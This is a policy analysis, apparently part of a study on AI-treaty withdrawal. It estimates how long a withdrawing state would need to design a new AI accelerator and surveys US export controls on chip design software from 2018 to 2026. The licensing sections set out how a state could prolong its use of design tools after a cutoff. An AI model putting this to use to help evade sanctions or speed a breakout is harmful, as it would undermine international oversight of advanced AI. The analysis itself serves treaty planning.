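The designers could also fall back on a slower SerDes. With 32 Gbps lanes, the H100's 36 lanes in each direction would carry 144 GB a second instead of 450. Sending 50 GB to a neighbour would take 0.35 seconds instead of 0.11, and the chips might have to wait for that transfer at every training step. About 113 lanes would restore the speed, if the chip had enough room along its edge and enough power for them. The designers could instead put the SerDes on a separate die, as in Huawei's first Ascend 910, using an older process that already has a proven SerDes block. This would need a die-to-die link and a more complicated package.

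All these fallbacks need an interface block that works on one of the state's processes. If the state has none, even an HBM2E PHY requires a new design and a test chip, though it leaves engineers more room for error because each bit lasts 278 picoseconds at 3.6 Gbps, compared with 156 at 6.4 Gbps. If the state has an older block, it could use it to make slower accelerators while its engineers tested a better one. The lack of a newer PHY would then reduce the performance of the first chips more than it delayed them.

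## Time to design a new AI accelerator

A withdrawing state without an accelerator design it can port would have to start from the architecture. Estimates of how long that takes differ, partly because they have different endpoints. *Design Conductor* gives 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip to reach the market. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) gives two to three years to design, make and deploy an accelerator. Meta has said that its hardware often reaches production two years after the design assumptions were set (quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*). HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years just to reach tape-out. Google and Meta build accelerators themselves, so their figures are probably the better guide.

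### Stages, staff and cost

Companies rarely publish how long each stage took or how many people worked on it, so the figures below are rough estimates for a large accelerator. They assume that an engineer costs $250,000 a year including overheads.

| Stage | Time | Engineers | Cost of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–6 months | 20 | $1–3 million |
| RTL | 6–12 months | 50 | $6–13 million |
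| Verification | 9–18 months | 120 | $23–45 million |
| Physical design and sign-off | 6–12 months | 80 | $10–20 million |

Verification accounts for slightly more than half the cost in these estimates, in line with *Design Conductor*, which puts it at over 50 percent of total spending. The engineers' time comes to $40–80 million, far less than the $400 million or more that a leading-edge chip is supposed to cost. Software for the chip, EDA licences, IP blocks, simulation servers and masks presumably make up most of the difference. A single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars.

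The stages would take 24 to 48 months if they ran one after another, but they overlap heavily. Verification engineers can write testbenches from the specification before the RTL exists, and physical designers try floorplans on unfinished RTL to find early which blocks are too big or too far apart. The overlap probably cuts the time to tape-out to 12 to 24 months. Making the masks and wafers, then packaging and testing the first chips, adds another 6 to 12 months.

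Once the team freezes the RTL, every change to the logic means redoing part of the layout and the checks. *Design Conductor* calls a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of the process, because it undoes finished work and can introduce new faults.

### Why verification takes so long

Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of what a chip might do. A block with 100 one-bit registers has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible states. A simulator that checked a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to cover them, and an accelerator has millions of registers. Formal tools can prove some properties without visiting every state, but they work best on small blocks. For everything else, engineers have to guess which situations are likely to cause trouble and test those.

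*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that every standard test missed. The circuit makes a candidate signature, checks that the numbers in it are small enough, and tries again if any is too large. It made that decision before the memory had delivered the last one or two numbers in each list. The fault mattered only if the sole oversized number was among those last few, and for one type of message that first happened on the fifth attempt. The engineers found the fault by feeding the circuit random messages and comparing its answers with a reference program's. Because they were using an FPGA, they could correct it by loading a new configuration, whereas a manufactured chip would have needed a respin.

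Faults also appear in the interactions between blocks that pass their own tests. According to Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, the finished product can fail under real workloads even after software has booted on an emulated version of the chip. Different teams may handle firmware, power management and error recovery, and nobody may have tested the three together.

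### Faults in first silicon

Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group have surveyed verification engineers for most of the past 20 years. Of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey, 320 worked on custom chips and the rest on FPGAs. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that they spent about half of project time on verification and that most projects were behind schedule. Only 5 percent of the custom-chip participants said the first version of their chip was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

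Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* puts first-silicon success at 32 percent for 2020 and 24 percent for 2022, and reports that 75 percent of projects were behind schedule in the 2024 survey. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparing that year with earlier ones is less reliable than comparing it with 2026. Siemens also sells verification software and benefits from alarm about these results. But many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which makes the survey more relevant here. A new team should probably expect to do worse than average, since Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own.

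In an earlier survey that SemiWiki summarises, the most common cause of a respin was faulty logic, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. A respin typically adds five to eight months. Engineers need perhaps one to three months to find the fault, correct the design and repeat sign-off, and making new masks and wafers takes the rest. A fault that is only in the wiring takes less time to fix, especially if the fab stopped some of the original wafers before the metal layers, because it can finish those wafers with the corrected masks.

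The 5 percent figure overstates the delay a government would face. Companies also order respins because a chip uses too much power or misses its target speed, and a government could accept those flaws. It could also disable a faulty feature or have programmers work around the fault. It would still need a respin if, say, the memory interface lost data, and the survey doesn't show how many faults are that serious.

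### Three companies' timelines

Google's first TPU is the best-known example of a fast project. In 2013 Google projected that three minutes of voice search per person per day would force it to double its data centres, and it started a high-priority project to build a chip for running neural networks. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, report that Google designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

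Google's engineers saved time by leaving features out of the chip. They put it on a card that plugged into an ordinary server, and had the server send it instructions so that it didn't need circuits to fetch them. They omitted support for sparse matrices, which contain mostly zeros, to deploy sooner, and chose the size of the main on-chip memory partly to simplify the compiler. Control logic, which is much harder to design than arithmetic units, took up only 2 percent of the die. The chip had a 256 by 256 multiply-add array, was made on a 28 nm process and ran at 700 MHz. Google bought GPUs for training.

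Google's later chips reuse much of the earlier designs. The block diagram of TPU v2, the first version for training, still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood in 2025. The engineers have mostly enlarged the existing parts and added more of them, which also makes the software easier to adapt. Yet the same engineers quote two to three years for an accelerator, so reuse may do more to reduce risk than to save time.

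Google, Amazon and Meta have turned to companies such as Broadcom and Marvell for design services and IP that are hard to replicate in-house, according to *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell*, a Reuters story on TechCentral.

Meta seems to work much faster. In March 2026 it announced four new chips, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, and planned to deploy all of them by the end of 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026). Techzine reports that Meta developed them with Broadcom in under two years, at about six-month intervals. The interval between chips can be much shorter than the time it takes to design one, because projects can overlap. A company that starts a two-year project every six months has four in progress at once. Meta also shortens each project by reusing chiplets (small dies that form part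 of a larger processor) and by using the same chassis, rack and network for the last three chips, according to StorageReview.

OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models, has the most striking schedule. OpenAI (2026) says that it and Broadcom took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes that no comparable chip has ever been developed faster. Other accounts start the clock earlier:

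- ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on the company's conference talk, counts the nine months from the first RTL. OpenAI had an architecture concept in late 2024, about a year before tape-out.
- Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.
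- Tom's Hardware reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had already worked together for more than 18 months, which implies at least 19 months before tape-out.

The work continued after tape-out. According to OpenAI's timeline, its Codex model was running on the chip in early 2026, though Shan and colleagues counted only three months of testing on real silicon by late August. By then a revised version, which should be about 25 percent more power-efficient, was in the fab. OpenAI plans to first deploy the chip by the end of 2026, about 30 months after hiring began, which is within the usual range for a leading-edge chip. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output only in late 2027.

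A government in a hurry might have put the first version into production, which could already run large language models in the lab. That would have avoided the wait for the revised chip but used more electricity.

Jalapeño was OpenAI's first chip, but its team included experienced designers. Google's 2017 paper on the first TPU lists all three people who presented Jalapeño at the conference, Richard Ho, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, among its 76 authors. Broadcom handled the physical design, according to Tom's Hardware, and Converge Digest lists Broadcom's SerDes and network switches among the parts of OpenAI's systems. Celestica worked on the boards and racks, and TSMC makes the chip on a 3 nm process. A withdrawing state would have to find a substitute for Broadcom, which may be harder than finding architects. China has a partial substitute in Huawei's HiSilicon, which does its own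 physical design.

### How commercial design agents work

OpenAI partly credits its own AI models for the speed. Since early 2026, the main EDA vendors have sold agents, which are language models that can run design tools and act on the results.

The agents rely on the vendors' established tools to check their work. For example, a model proposes a correction to the RTL and runs a simulator, and if the simulation fails, it reads the output, changes the code and tries again. Cadence's agent works with the company's Xcelium simulator and Jasper formal checker, and one of Synopsys' agents runs Fusion Compiler, its synthesis and layout tool. Siemens' agents work with the Questa simulator and the Calibre sign-off tool. Synopsys says people will still make the crucial approvals, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). The .aix agents from Empyrean,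 China's largest EDA vendor, run on a Chinese open-source language model, and the company's sign-off engines evaluate the results, according to udn's *讓晶片設計24小時不間斷 陸國產EDA巨頭華大九天殺進Agent賽道* (2026).

| Vendor | Task | Claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | One round of RTL verification | From five weeks to under a day |
| Synopsys | Specification to verified RTL | Twice as fast, up to five times in select cases |
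| Siemens | Measuring the behaviour of a cell library | More than ten times as fast |
| Empyrean | One circuit-layout task | From four weeks to one |

These are the vendors' own figures, and they use different baselines. Synopsys compares its agents with a team that takes four to six months, so doubling the speed saves two to three months. That baseline probably describes a large block or a modest chip, since verifying a whole accelerator takes longer. Empyrean also says its agents cut the tuning and layout of analogue circuits from weeks or months to less than a day, a much larger speedup than its chairman claimed for the layout task. In a more modest result that is easier to interpret, Empyrean's agents designed more than 200 new standard cells for an open-source processor, 118 of them useful, and raised its top clock speed from 1.81 to 1.83 GHz, about 1 percent.

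The largest claimed speedups are in RTL and verification, because RTL and testbenches are code and a simulator gives a fairly clear pass or fail. Placement and routing are harder to speed up. Rob Knoth of Cadence told Tom's Hardware that some of these tools take "days to weeks" for a single run. An agent can choose the next run better, but it still has to wait for each one to finish. Layout also involves trading off speed, power and area, so the model gets less definite feedback.

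OpenAI's results are also a reason for caution. Its engineers say AI assistance made Jalapeño's matrix units about 10 percent smaller and its vector units 8 percent smaller, which improves the chip but doesn't show how much time AI saved. The clearest time saving may have been in software. Shan and colleagues report that Codex wrote the routines for one of DeepSeek's models without help from the OpenAI engineers who normally do that work. Software often delays the use of a new chip, so this could matter a good deal to a state, though only after production had begun.

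In the 2026 survey, 82.8 percent of participants used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. The survey's poor first-silicon results are therefore weak evidence about the new agents, and most of those chips must have been designed before the agents went on sale.

### What agents have designed on their own

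In 2026, academic and start-up projects took AI-made designs as far as finished layouts, but for very small chips. *Design Conductor*, from the start-up Verkor, turned a 219-word specification into a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout met timing at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target. However, Verkor used ASAP7, an academic process kit that imitates a 7 nm process but that no fab runs. Without its caches, the processor covers 2,809 square micrometres, about 1/290,000 of the area of an H100. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites a later Verkor paper whose title describes an AI accelerator built in 80 hours.

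*ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that went from a written specification to a complete layout for a small processor system, with no human help after the start. The 5.42 mm² design passed its timing, design-rule and layout-versus-schematic checks. It has 224,181 standard cells, or a little over 2 million transistors at about ten per cell, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Students have gone a step further by submitting designs for manufacture. In the competition described in *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), they used a language model to write and revise RTL, and accepted or rejected each version based on simulators and other standard tools. Eleven designs passed sign-off for a 130 nm process, though mentors and professional engineers finished nine of them. The paper states that the model did not autonomously design a correct chip. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) reports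 that 18 high-school students without prior experience worked in eight groups, and each group designed a simple video chip in a 90-minute session. Design time is no longer much of an obstacle for trivial chips.

Park and colleagues give better evidence on reliability. They logged 232 tasks over about six months as an AI agent worked on their encryption accelerator, from RTL to a working FPGA card. The agent succeeded in 71.6 percent of the tasks, with rates of 85 percent for documentation, 53 percent for synthesis and optimisation, and 50 percent for integration and getting the hardware to run. About half of the outputs whose edits the team tracked needed correction, and the agent confidently gave a wrong diagnosis ten times. Park and colleagues think it did worst when the information it needed was in the physical hardware and not in any file it could read.

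This matters most for a state with little chip-design experience. Its engineers would depend on agents most during bring-up, when the first chips return with unexplained faults, and Park's agent did no better than a coin toss at that stage. That result comes from one project, with 14 tasks in that category, and newer models may do better. As of late 2026, Jalapeño is the strongest public example of AI assistance on a working leading-edge accelerator, and experienced people designed it.

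### Which stages can shrink

A simple calculation shows the effect of the stages that software can't hurry. If a project needs 18 months to reach tape-out and 9 months afterwards, the midpoints of the ranges above, then

total time = 18 ÷ speed-up + 9

If agents double the speed of all the design work, the project takes 18 months instead of 27. At five times the speed it takes 12.6 months, and even if design were instant it would take 9. No vendor has demonstrated a fivefold speedup across a whole accelerator. Doubling seems possible for an experienced team, though placement and routing would have to speed up as well.

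Some of the 9 months can be cut too. A fab can move a few wafers ahead of everything else in the queue, which may roughly halve their time in the fab. But the fab still has to build every layer in order, and engineers can't debug the chips until they have them. AI can help interpret the test results, within the limits that Park and colleagues found.

A state could also gamble by starting production wafers as soon as the masks were ready, without waiting for the first chips. If the design worked, this would remove nearly all of the 9 months from breakout time. If it failed, the state would lose those wafers and several months of the fab's capacity. The survey suggests that a complicated chip would have a poor chance of working, which is one reason a state might choose a simple one.

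### What a simpler accelerator would save

Verification work depends more on how many different circuits a chip has than on its area. Engineers can verify one core thoroughly and repeat it 30 times, which leaves most of the remaining risk in the connections and the shared memory. They can also leave out features that commercial customers expect, such as support for many number formats or dividing one chip among several users. A lower clock speed makes the layout easier. At the first TPU's 700 MHz, signals have 1,429 picoseconds to travel each path, instead of 1,000 at 1 GHz, so engineers need fewer rounds of placement and routing.

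Google's first TPU took 15 months, compared with the two to three years Google now quotes. But it was a simpler chip than a state would need to train large models. It did 8-bit integer arithmetic and had no HBM or fast links to other chips. Its memory supplied only 34 GB a second, which limited the speed of four of the six applications Google tested. At that rate, reading the 50 GB model from the earlier example would take about 1.5 seconds per token, compared with 15 milliseconds with four stacks of HBM3. In 2017, Jouppi and colleagues calculated that using the faster memory of a contemporary GPU would have tripled the chip's performance.

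A simple training accelerator would need floating-point arithmetic, HBM and chip-to-chip links, so it would take longer to design than a chip like the first TPU. If the state had an experienced team and interface blocks that already worked on its process, 10 to 14 months to tape-out seems plausible. Making and testing the first chips would add 6 months, for a total of 16 to 20 months, which is 7 to 11 months less than the 27-month midpoint. If agents also halved the design time, the total would be 11 to 13 months. A state would be unwise to count on this, because it would have to tape out within 5 to 7 months of starting the architecture, and OpenAI and Broadcom needed about a year to tape out from their architecture concept.

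Simplifying the processor would save much less time if the team lacked working interface blocks. The team could finish the compute array early and then wait for a new PHY to come back from its first test run. A state that had already built one accelerator would do better to enlarge it, as Google has done since TPU v2, than to design a simple chip from scratch.

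## US restrictions on chip design software, 2018 to 2026

These schedules all assume that the engineers have working design tools. Since 2018 the United States has cut off several Chinese companies from such tools, and in 2025 it briefly cut off the whole country. This record is the closest we have to a test of what a treaty coalition could do to a state that withdrew.

### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned US companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for seven years. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The ban, known as a denial order, covered everything subject to US export rules, from phone processors to design software. Within a month ZTE said it had stopped its main operations. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and put $400 million in escrow.

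The 2018 US export ban on ZTE provides little evidence about the effect of losing design tools, even though ZTE designs some of its own chips. ZTE stopped its main operations because it couldn't buy the American parts in its products. The ban also lasted only about three months, which is too short for a lack of design software to affect what a company sells.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies may not supply without a licence. The listing, which is still in force, obliged American vendors of chip design software to stop sending Huawei new tools, updates and support, but it did not stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. A year later the department extended US rules to chips that foreign foundries made from Huawei's designs on American equipment, and TSMC's deliveries to Huawei ended in September 2020.

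For about 16 months, Huawei had lost its American software suppliers but still had its foundry. During that time HiSilicon finished the Kirin 9000, the most advanced chip it had designed. Losing the suppliers seems to have done little immediate harm, but HiSilicon had probably started the Kirin 9000 before the listing, and it still had the software it had already installed. After September 2020 Huawei had neither the suppliers nor the foundry, and it took at least two years to get a redesigned Ascend accelerator. Outsiders can't tell how much of that delay came from each loss.

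The 2020 rule also made chip designs subject to US rules if Huawei produced them with certain American software, even an old copy. A foreign foundry that depends on American equipment has to follow such a rule, but a withdrawing state could tell its own fab to ignore it.

### Controls on particular technologies

In August 2022 the United States restricted software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a newer type than SMIC uses. It acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate export controls, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Exports of these tools to about 150 countries, including China, now require a licence.

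EDA vendors removed gate-all-around support from the software they sold in China, but customers who had already downloaded the full versions could keep using them without updates or support. The control has lasted more than four years with little visible effect on Chinese chips, presumably because Chinese foundries weren't making gate-all-around transistors. It mainly affects Chinese companies that want to design chips for Samsung's 3 nm or TSMC's 2 nm process. It would hardly matter to a state that withdrew with its own gate-all-around fab, since the companies designing for that fab would already have the tools.

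According to CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, one of the four aims of the broader October 2022 rules was to keep China from designing high-end chips by blocking its access to American design software. But Richardson and Aarne describe the software part of these rules as targeting Chinese companies on the Entity List, so a Shanghai start-up not on the list could still license the same tools.

In September 2024 BIS added controls on gate-all-around technology, covering know-how as well as software. US law counts giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the controls also affected sharing within American companies. BIS therefore included a general licence that let companies keep sharing the technology with foreign nationals from specified countries.

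The December 2024 rules came closer to restricting the software an accelerator designer needs. According to Reinsch and Junusova, the rules covered software for designing multi-die packages and for simulating manufacturing processes. Exporters need a licence if they know that a customer in China will use these tools for advanced chips. BIS also put software keys under the same controls as the programs they unlock, so renewing a Chinese customer's key counts as a separate export.

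The same package added 140 companies to the Entity List, 136 of them Chinese, including the EDA vendor Empyrean. Listing a software vendor aims to slow the development of a replacement for American tools, rather than to cut off the chip designers who use them. The listing doesn't seem to have stopped Empyrean, which was selling AI design agents by 2026, though its products might have improved faster with American components and software.

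### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to export design software (category 3D991) or design technology, which includes IP blocks (3E991), if any party to the deal was in China. The requirement also covered Chinese military users in other countries, according to a company filing quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*. Siemens got a letter the same day. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, after publishing quarterly results, and withdrew its financial forecasts (Synopsys 2025).

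BIS used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. These letters have usually named a particular customer or destination. In November 2021, for example, BIS sent Cadence one about a single Chinese customer that it suspected of being a front for a military university, according to a Justice Department filing. Kirkland & Ellis call the 2025 version novel because it treated all of China as the risk. BIS had used a similar letter the month before to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 accelerator in China.

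Letters are quick to send and easy to withdraw. They bind only the companies that receive them, so a smaller vendor without a letter could have kept selling. Three letters were enough in this case because three vendors sell most of the software.

Synopsys told its staff in China that the rules "broadly prohibit" sales there, and it suspended sales, shipments and new orders, according to an internal memo that Reuters obtained and TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) describes. The vendors didn't all stop at once. A source at a Chinese chip designer told Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) that by 29 May the company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens' Calibre, but could still get Synopsys' software.

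Losing updates to Calibre could have hurt more than losing updates to most other tools, because designers use it for the final checks before tape-out. TrendForce cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr's claim that more than 90 percent of chip designers use Calibre. Without updates, a designer might not be able to run a foundry's newest rule files. Richardson and Aarne estimate roughly one PDK revision a month. At that rate, the ban would have spanned only one or two revisions, and many companies could have finished a chip on an older version.

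### Withdrawal after 40 days

BIS rescinded the letters on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) announced the same day that it was working to restore access, and Siemens confirmed the next day in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that it had restored access and resumed sales and support. The restrictions lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys.

The United States lifted its restrictions on chip design software exports to China as part of a trade agreement, according to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). China had been restricting exports of rare earth minerals. Kirkland & Ellis thought the letters imposing the software restrictions were partly meant as leverage in talks over those minerals, and had suggested that Washington might withdraw the letters if the two governments eased tensions. Chinese companies could presumably guess this too,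 which gave them a good reason to wait a few weeks instead of moving their designs to other tools.

Nobody appears to have published an example of a Chinese chip that missed its tape-out because of the ban. This is unsurprising, because most design work could continue on installed tools. Even if the ban had halted all work, a 27-month project, the midpoint of the ranges for a new accelerator, would have lost 5 percent of its time. The lasting effects are customers' wariness of Synopsys' IP and new business for domestic vendors, which show up in sales figures rather than tape-out dates.

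### How much of China's design work a cutoff reaches

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supplied about 74 percent of the world's EDA software in 2024, according to TrendForce. Their share of the Chinese market is usually estimated at around 80 percent, a 2023 figure that Reinsch and Junusova attribute to ICwise, a Shanghai consultancy. Reinsch and Junusova also give a share of 90 percent for 2021 and, elsewhere in the same paper, put the current share at nearly 70 percent.

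Estimates of the size of China's EDA market are even harder to reconcile. Reinsch and Junusova put it at $1.69 billion in 2023, while an AI-written digest on Caixin's page about the blocked downloads gives about $3.75 billion for 2024. In 2024 Synopsys earned $989.5 million in China and Cadence $550 million, about $1.54 billion together. If the market was worth $3.75 billion and the three vendors held 80 percent of it, Siemens would have had to earn nearly $1.5 billion there, about three-quarters of its worldwide EDA revenue, assuming it had 13 percent of a $15 billion global market. Either the $3.75 billion or the 80 percent must be wrong. The smaller market estimate may be closer, though Synopsys and Cadence also sell IP and testing hardware, which some market counts leave out.

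Chinese designers may still need the vendors' tools even though the vendors' share has fallen. If the proven Chinese tools are mostly for analogue circuits and older processes, as Randall thought, a company could replace many of its licences and still depend on Synopsys or Siemens to design an advanced accelerator. The effect on a breakout depends on how many steps of an advanced design still need a foreign tool, which revenue shares don't measure.

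China provided about 16 percent of Synopsys' revenue in 2024 and 12 percent of Cadence's, and a permanent ban would cost the two companies roughly $1.5 billion a year. A coalition responding to a treaty withdrawal would probably accept that loss, but vendors would still lobby against any ban imposed as a precaution while the treaty was still in force.

### American tools in China in late 2026

The gate-all-around control, the December 2024 rules and the licence requirements for companies on the Entity List still apply. But the United States does not appear to have revived the countrywide ban on China, and the vendors are looking for more business there.

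In October 2026 Synopsys said it was looking for Chinese AI laboratories to work with on design tools for the Chinese market. IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), which relays a report by Nikkei Asia, says the tools would resemble GPT-Synopsys, a model for automating chip design that Synopsys is developing with OpenAI. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys' chief product management officer, said companies now need to complete a chip's whole design flow within a year.

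If these partnerships happen, they could make the effects of a later cutoff harder to judge. A Chinese laboratory would presumably keep its own language model but lose Synopsys' support for the simulators and layout tools that the model runs. Engineers could then try the model with Chinese tools. It might work much less well because it would have been trained to use Synopsys' software, but the state would keep whatever the laboratory had learned about automating design.

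### The rule of November 2026

The newest measure mostly concerns computing power, and its announcement doesn't mention design software. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a set threshold, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s.

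A less prominent part of the rule tightens the conditions under which foundries can make advanced chips for other companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes an early version from October 2023, which gave foundries warning signs for recognising restricted designs. Huawei reportedly still got TSMC dies through Sophgo.

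In January 2025 BIS replaced judgement with a presumption. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry has to treat any logic chip it makes on an advanced process as a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The foundry has three ways to do this. The first depends on who designed the chip, which must be an "approved" or an "authorized" designer. Approved designers are companies that BIS has vetted and named. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that authorized designers must have no Chinese parent company and must give the foundry information, which it passes on to BIS. The other two ways rely on the foundry or an approved packaging company certifying details of the finished chip, chiefly that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has about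 80 billion.)

The November rule removes those two certificates for designers based in China or a long list of other countries, or whose parent company is based there. The list includes Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. For example, a Singapore company might design a 5 nm phone processor with 15 billion transistors. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, certify the transistor count and ship it without a licence. Now the certificate doesn't help, and the company generally needs to be approved or authorized.

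If a restricted chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs a licence to ship it, even to a customer in a friendly country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that only companies based in Taiwan or in two groups of close US partners can become authorized. Israeli chip designers are therefore likely to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

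Authorized status is also temporary. In April, BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date an applicant counts as authorized for 180 days, so a company that applied on the last day would stay authorized until late June 2027 while BIS considered its case. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and may still change it. It is too early to see any effect on Chinese design work.

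This rule controls where companies can have their designs made. A Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can still license unrestricted American tools and finish a layout with them, but it can't easily send the layout to TSMC or Samsung. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the purpose is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced fabs in third countries.

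While the rule holds, foundries have to find out who their customers really are and report some of what they learn, which would help treaty inspectors work out which companies have accelerator designs. But designers who can't use TSMC will tend to redo their layouts for SMIC or another domestic foundry, as they would under the ban on foreign manufacture that China's Commerce Ministry reportedly considered. So although the rule slows Chinese companies now, it might shorten a Chinese breakout later.

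### Reading the record

None of these measures shows what happens when an industry loses its design tools for a year or more and nothing else changes.

| Cutoff | How long it lasted | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Three months | ZTE lost all its American parts too |
| Huawei, from 2019 | More than seven years so far | Huawei lost American parts at once and TSMC after 16 months |
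| Gate-all-around tools, from 2022 | More than four years so far | Chinese foundries weren't making this kind of chip |
| All of China, 2025 | 40 days | Too short to affect a two-year project |

Huawei's case lasted longest and involved an accelerator, but its two-year gap is an uncertain guide to the delay from losing design tools. The gap also includes the loss of TSMC, so it could be an upper limit on that delay only if Huawei really lost the tools. Richardson and Aarne suspect that it used installed copies or bought access through intermediaries. If so, a state with no tools could be delayed for longer. A state that kept its installed software and had its own fab might lose much less time than Huawei did.

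The 2025 ban is better evidence of how quickly a cutoff can happen. Within six days of the first letters, a Chinese designer had lost downloads from two of the three vendors. A coalition could probably act as quickly after a withdrawal, and faster if the governments agreed on the letters in advance. But customers could still get Synopsys' software during those six days. A state that gave 12 months' notice under the treaty by Scher and colleagues could use that time to download current versions, renew its licences for as long as possible and train more engineers. To prevent this, the coalition would have to stop supplying tools when the state gave notice, or earlier if it saw signs of preparation.

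The state's companies would also need to believe that the cutoff would last. In 2025 they could expect a trade deal, so it made sense to keep using the tools they had. After a withdrawal over superintelligence they would not expect one, and a government preparing for a breakout would order them to switch tools immediately. The disruption could be worse than in 2025 for the first few months, because engineers would be learning new software in the middle of projects. It could also end sooner than the commercial record suggests, if the government was willing to force every designer to use and debug the same domestic tools.

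Better evidence may already exist in China. The most informative companies would be chip designers that were using a domestic foundry when Washington put them on the Entity List, since they lost American tool support but kept their foundry. Comparing their tape-out dates before and after the listing with those of similar unlisted companies would give a rough estimate of how much losing that support slows chip design. Chinese designers don't usually publish these dates, but SMIC and its customers have them, and an inspectorate with access to fab records could make the comparison.

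## Whether installed design software keeps working after a cutoff

During the 2025 ban, Chinese engineers could keep using the software already on their servers. A withdrawing state would want to do the same for much longer. Its licences would determine how long it could do so legally. After that, continued use would depend on how much its engineers need the vendor.

### How vendors license the tools

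Chip companies mostly rent their design software. Cadence's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes time-based licences that generally last two to three years and let customers install every update released during the term. A small portion of Cadence's software comes with a perpetual licence, which never expires but gives no right to new technology. Cadence treats the software, updates and technical support in a time-based contract as one combined obligation, so a customer that loses the contract loses all three.

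The programs need keys to run. The vendor sends the customer a licence file that lists the tools the customer has paid for, how many people can use each one at once, and the date each key expires. The customer loads the file onto a licence server, an ordinary computer usually kept in its own building. When an engineer starts a tool, it checks out an available licence from the server, then returns it when the engineer closes the tool. The server doesn't normally have to contact the vendor. A vendor cutting off a customer therefore can't simply switch off the installed tools, but it can refuse to send the next set of keys.

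In April 2025, for example, the computing service of the University of Michigan's engineering college (CAEN) warned that 32 Synopsys products, including the main synthesis, layout and timing tools, would stop working at midnight on the 30th (*Possible Synopsys License Expiration Outage*, 2025). The university had renewed its licences, but the new licence files hadn't arrived. Synopsys sent a temporary licence that lasted until 6 May and expected to deliver a full year's licence by then. Without the temporary licence, the tools would have stopped on 30 April.

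Cloud tools are the exception, since the vendor can end access the same day. A state preparing to withdraw would presumably avoid them or move its projects back to its own servers first.

### When the keys would run out

A cutoff ends bug fixes, updates for new versions of the foundry's PDK, help from the vendor's experts, and the right to run the tools. That right can last longest, because it ends only when the licence keys expire. The table shows the average number of months a licence would have left on the day a state withdrew, assuming that expiry dates fall evenly across the year and that keys last as long as the contract.

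| When vendors stop selling | Two-year licences | Three-year licences |
|---|---|---|
| At withdrawal, just after the state has renewed everything | 24 months | 36 months |
| At withdrawal, with no special preparation | 12 months | 18 months |
| When the state gives 12 months' notice | 3 months | 8 months |

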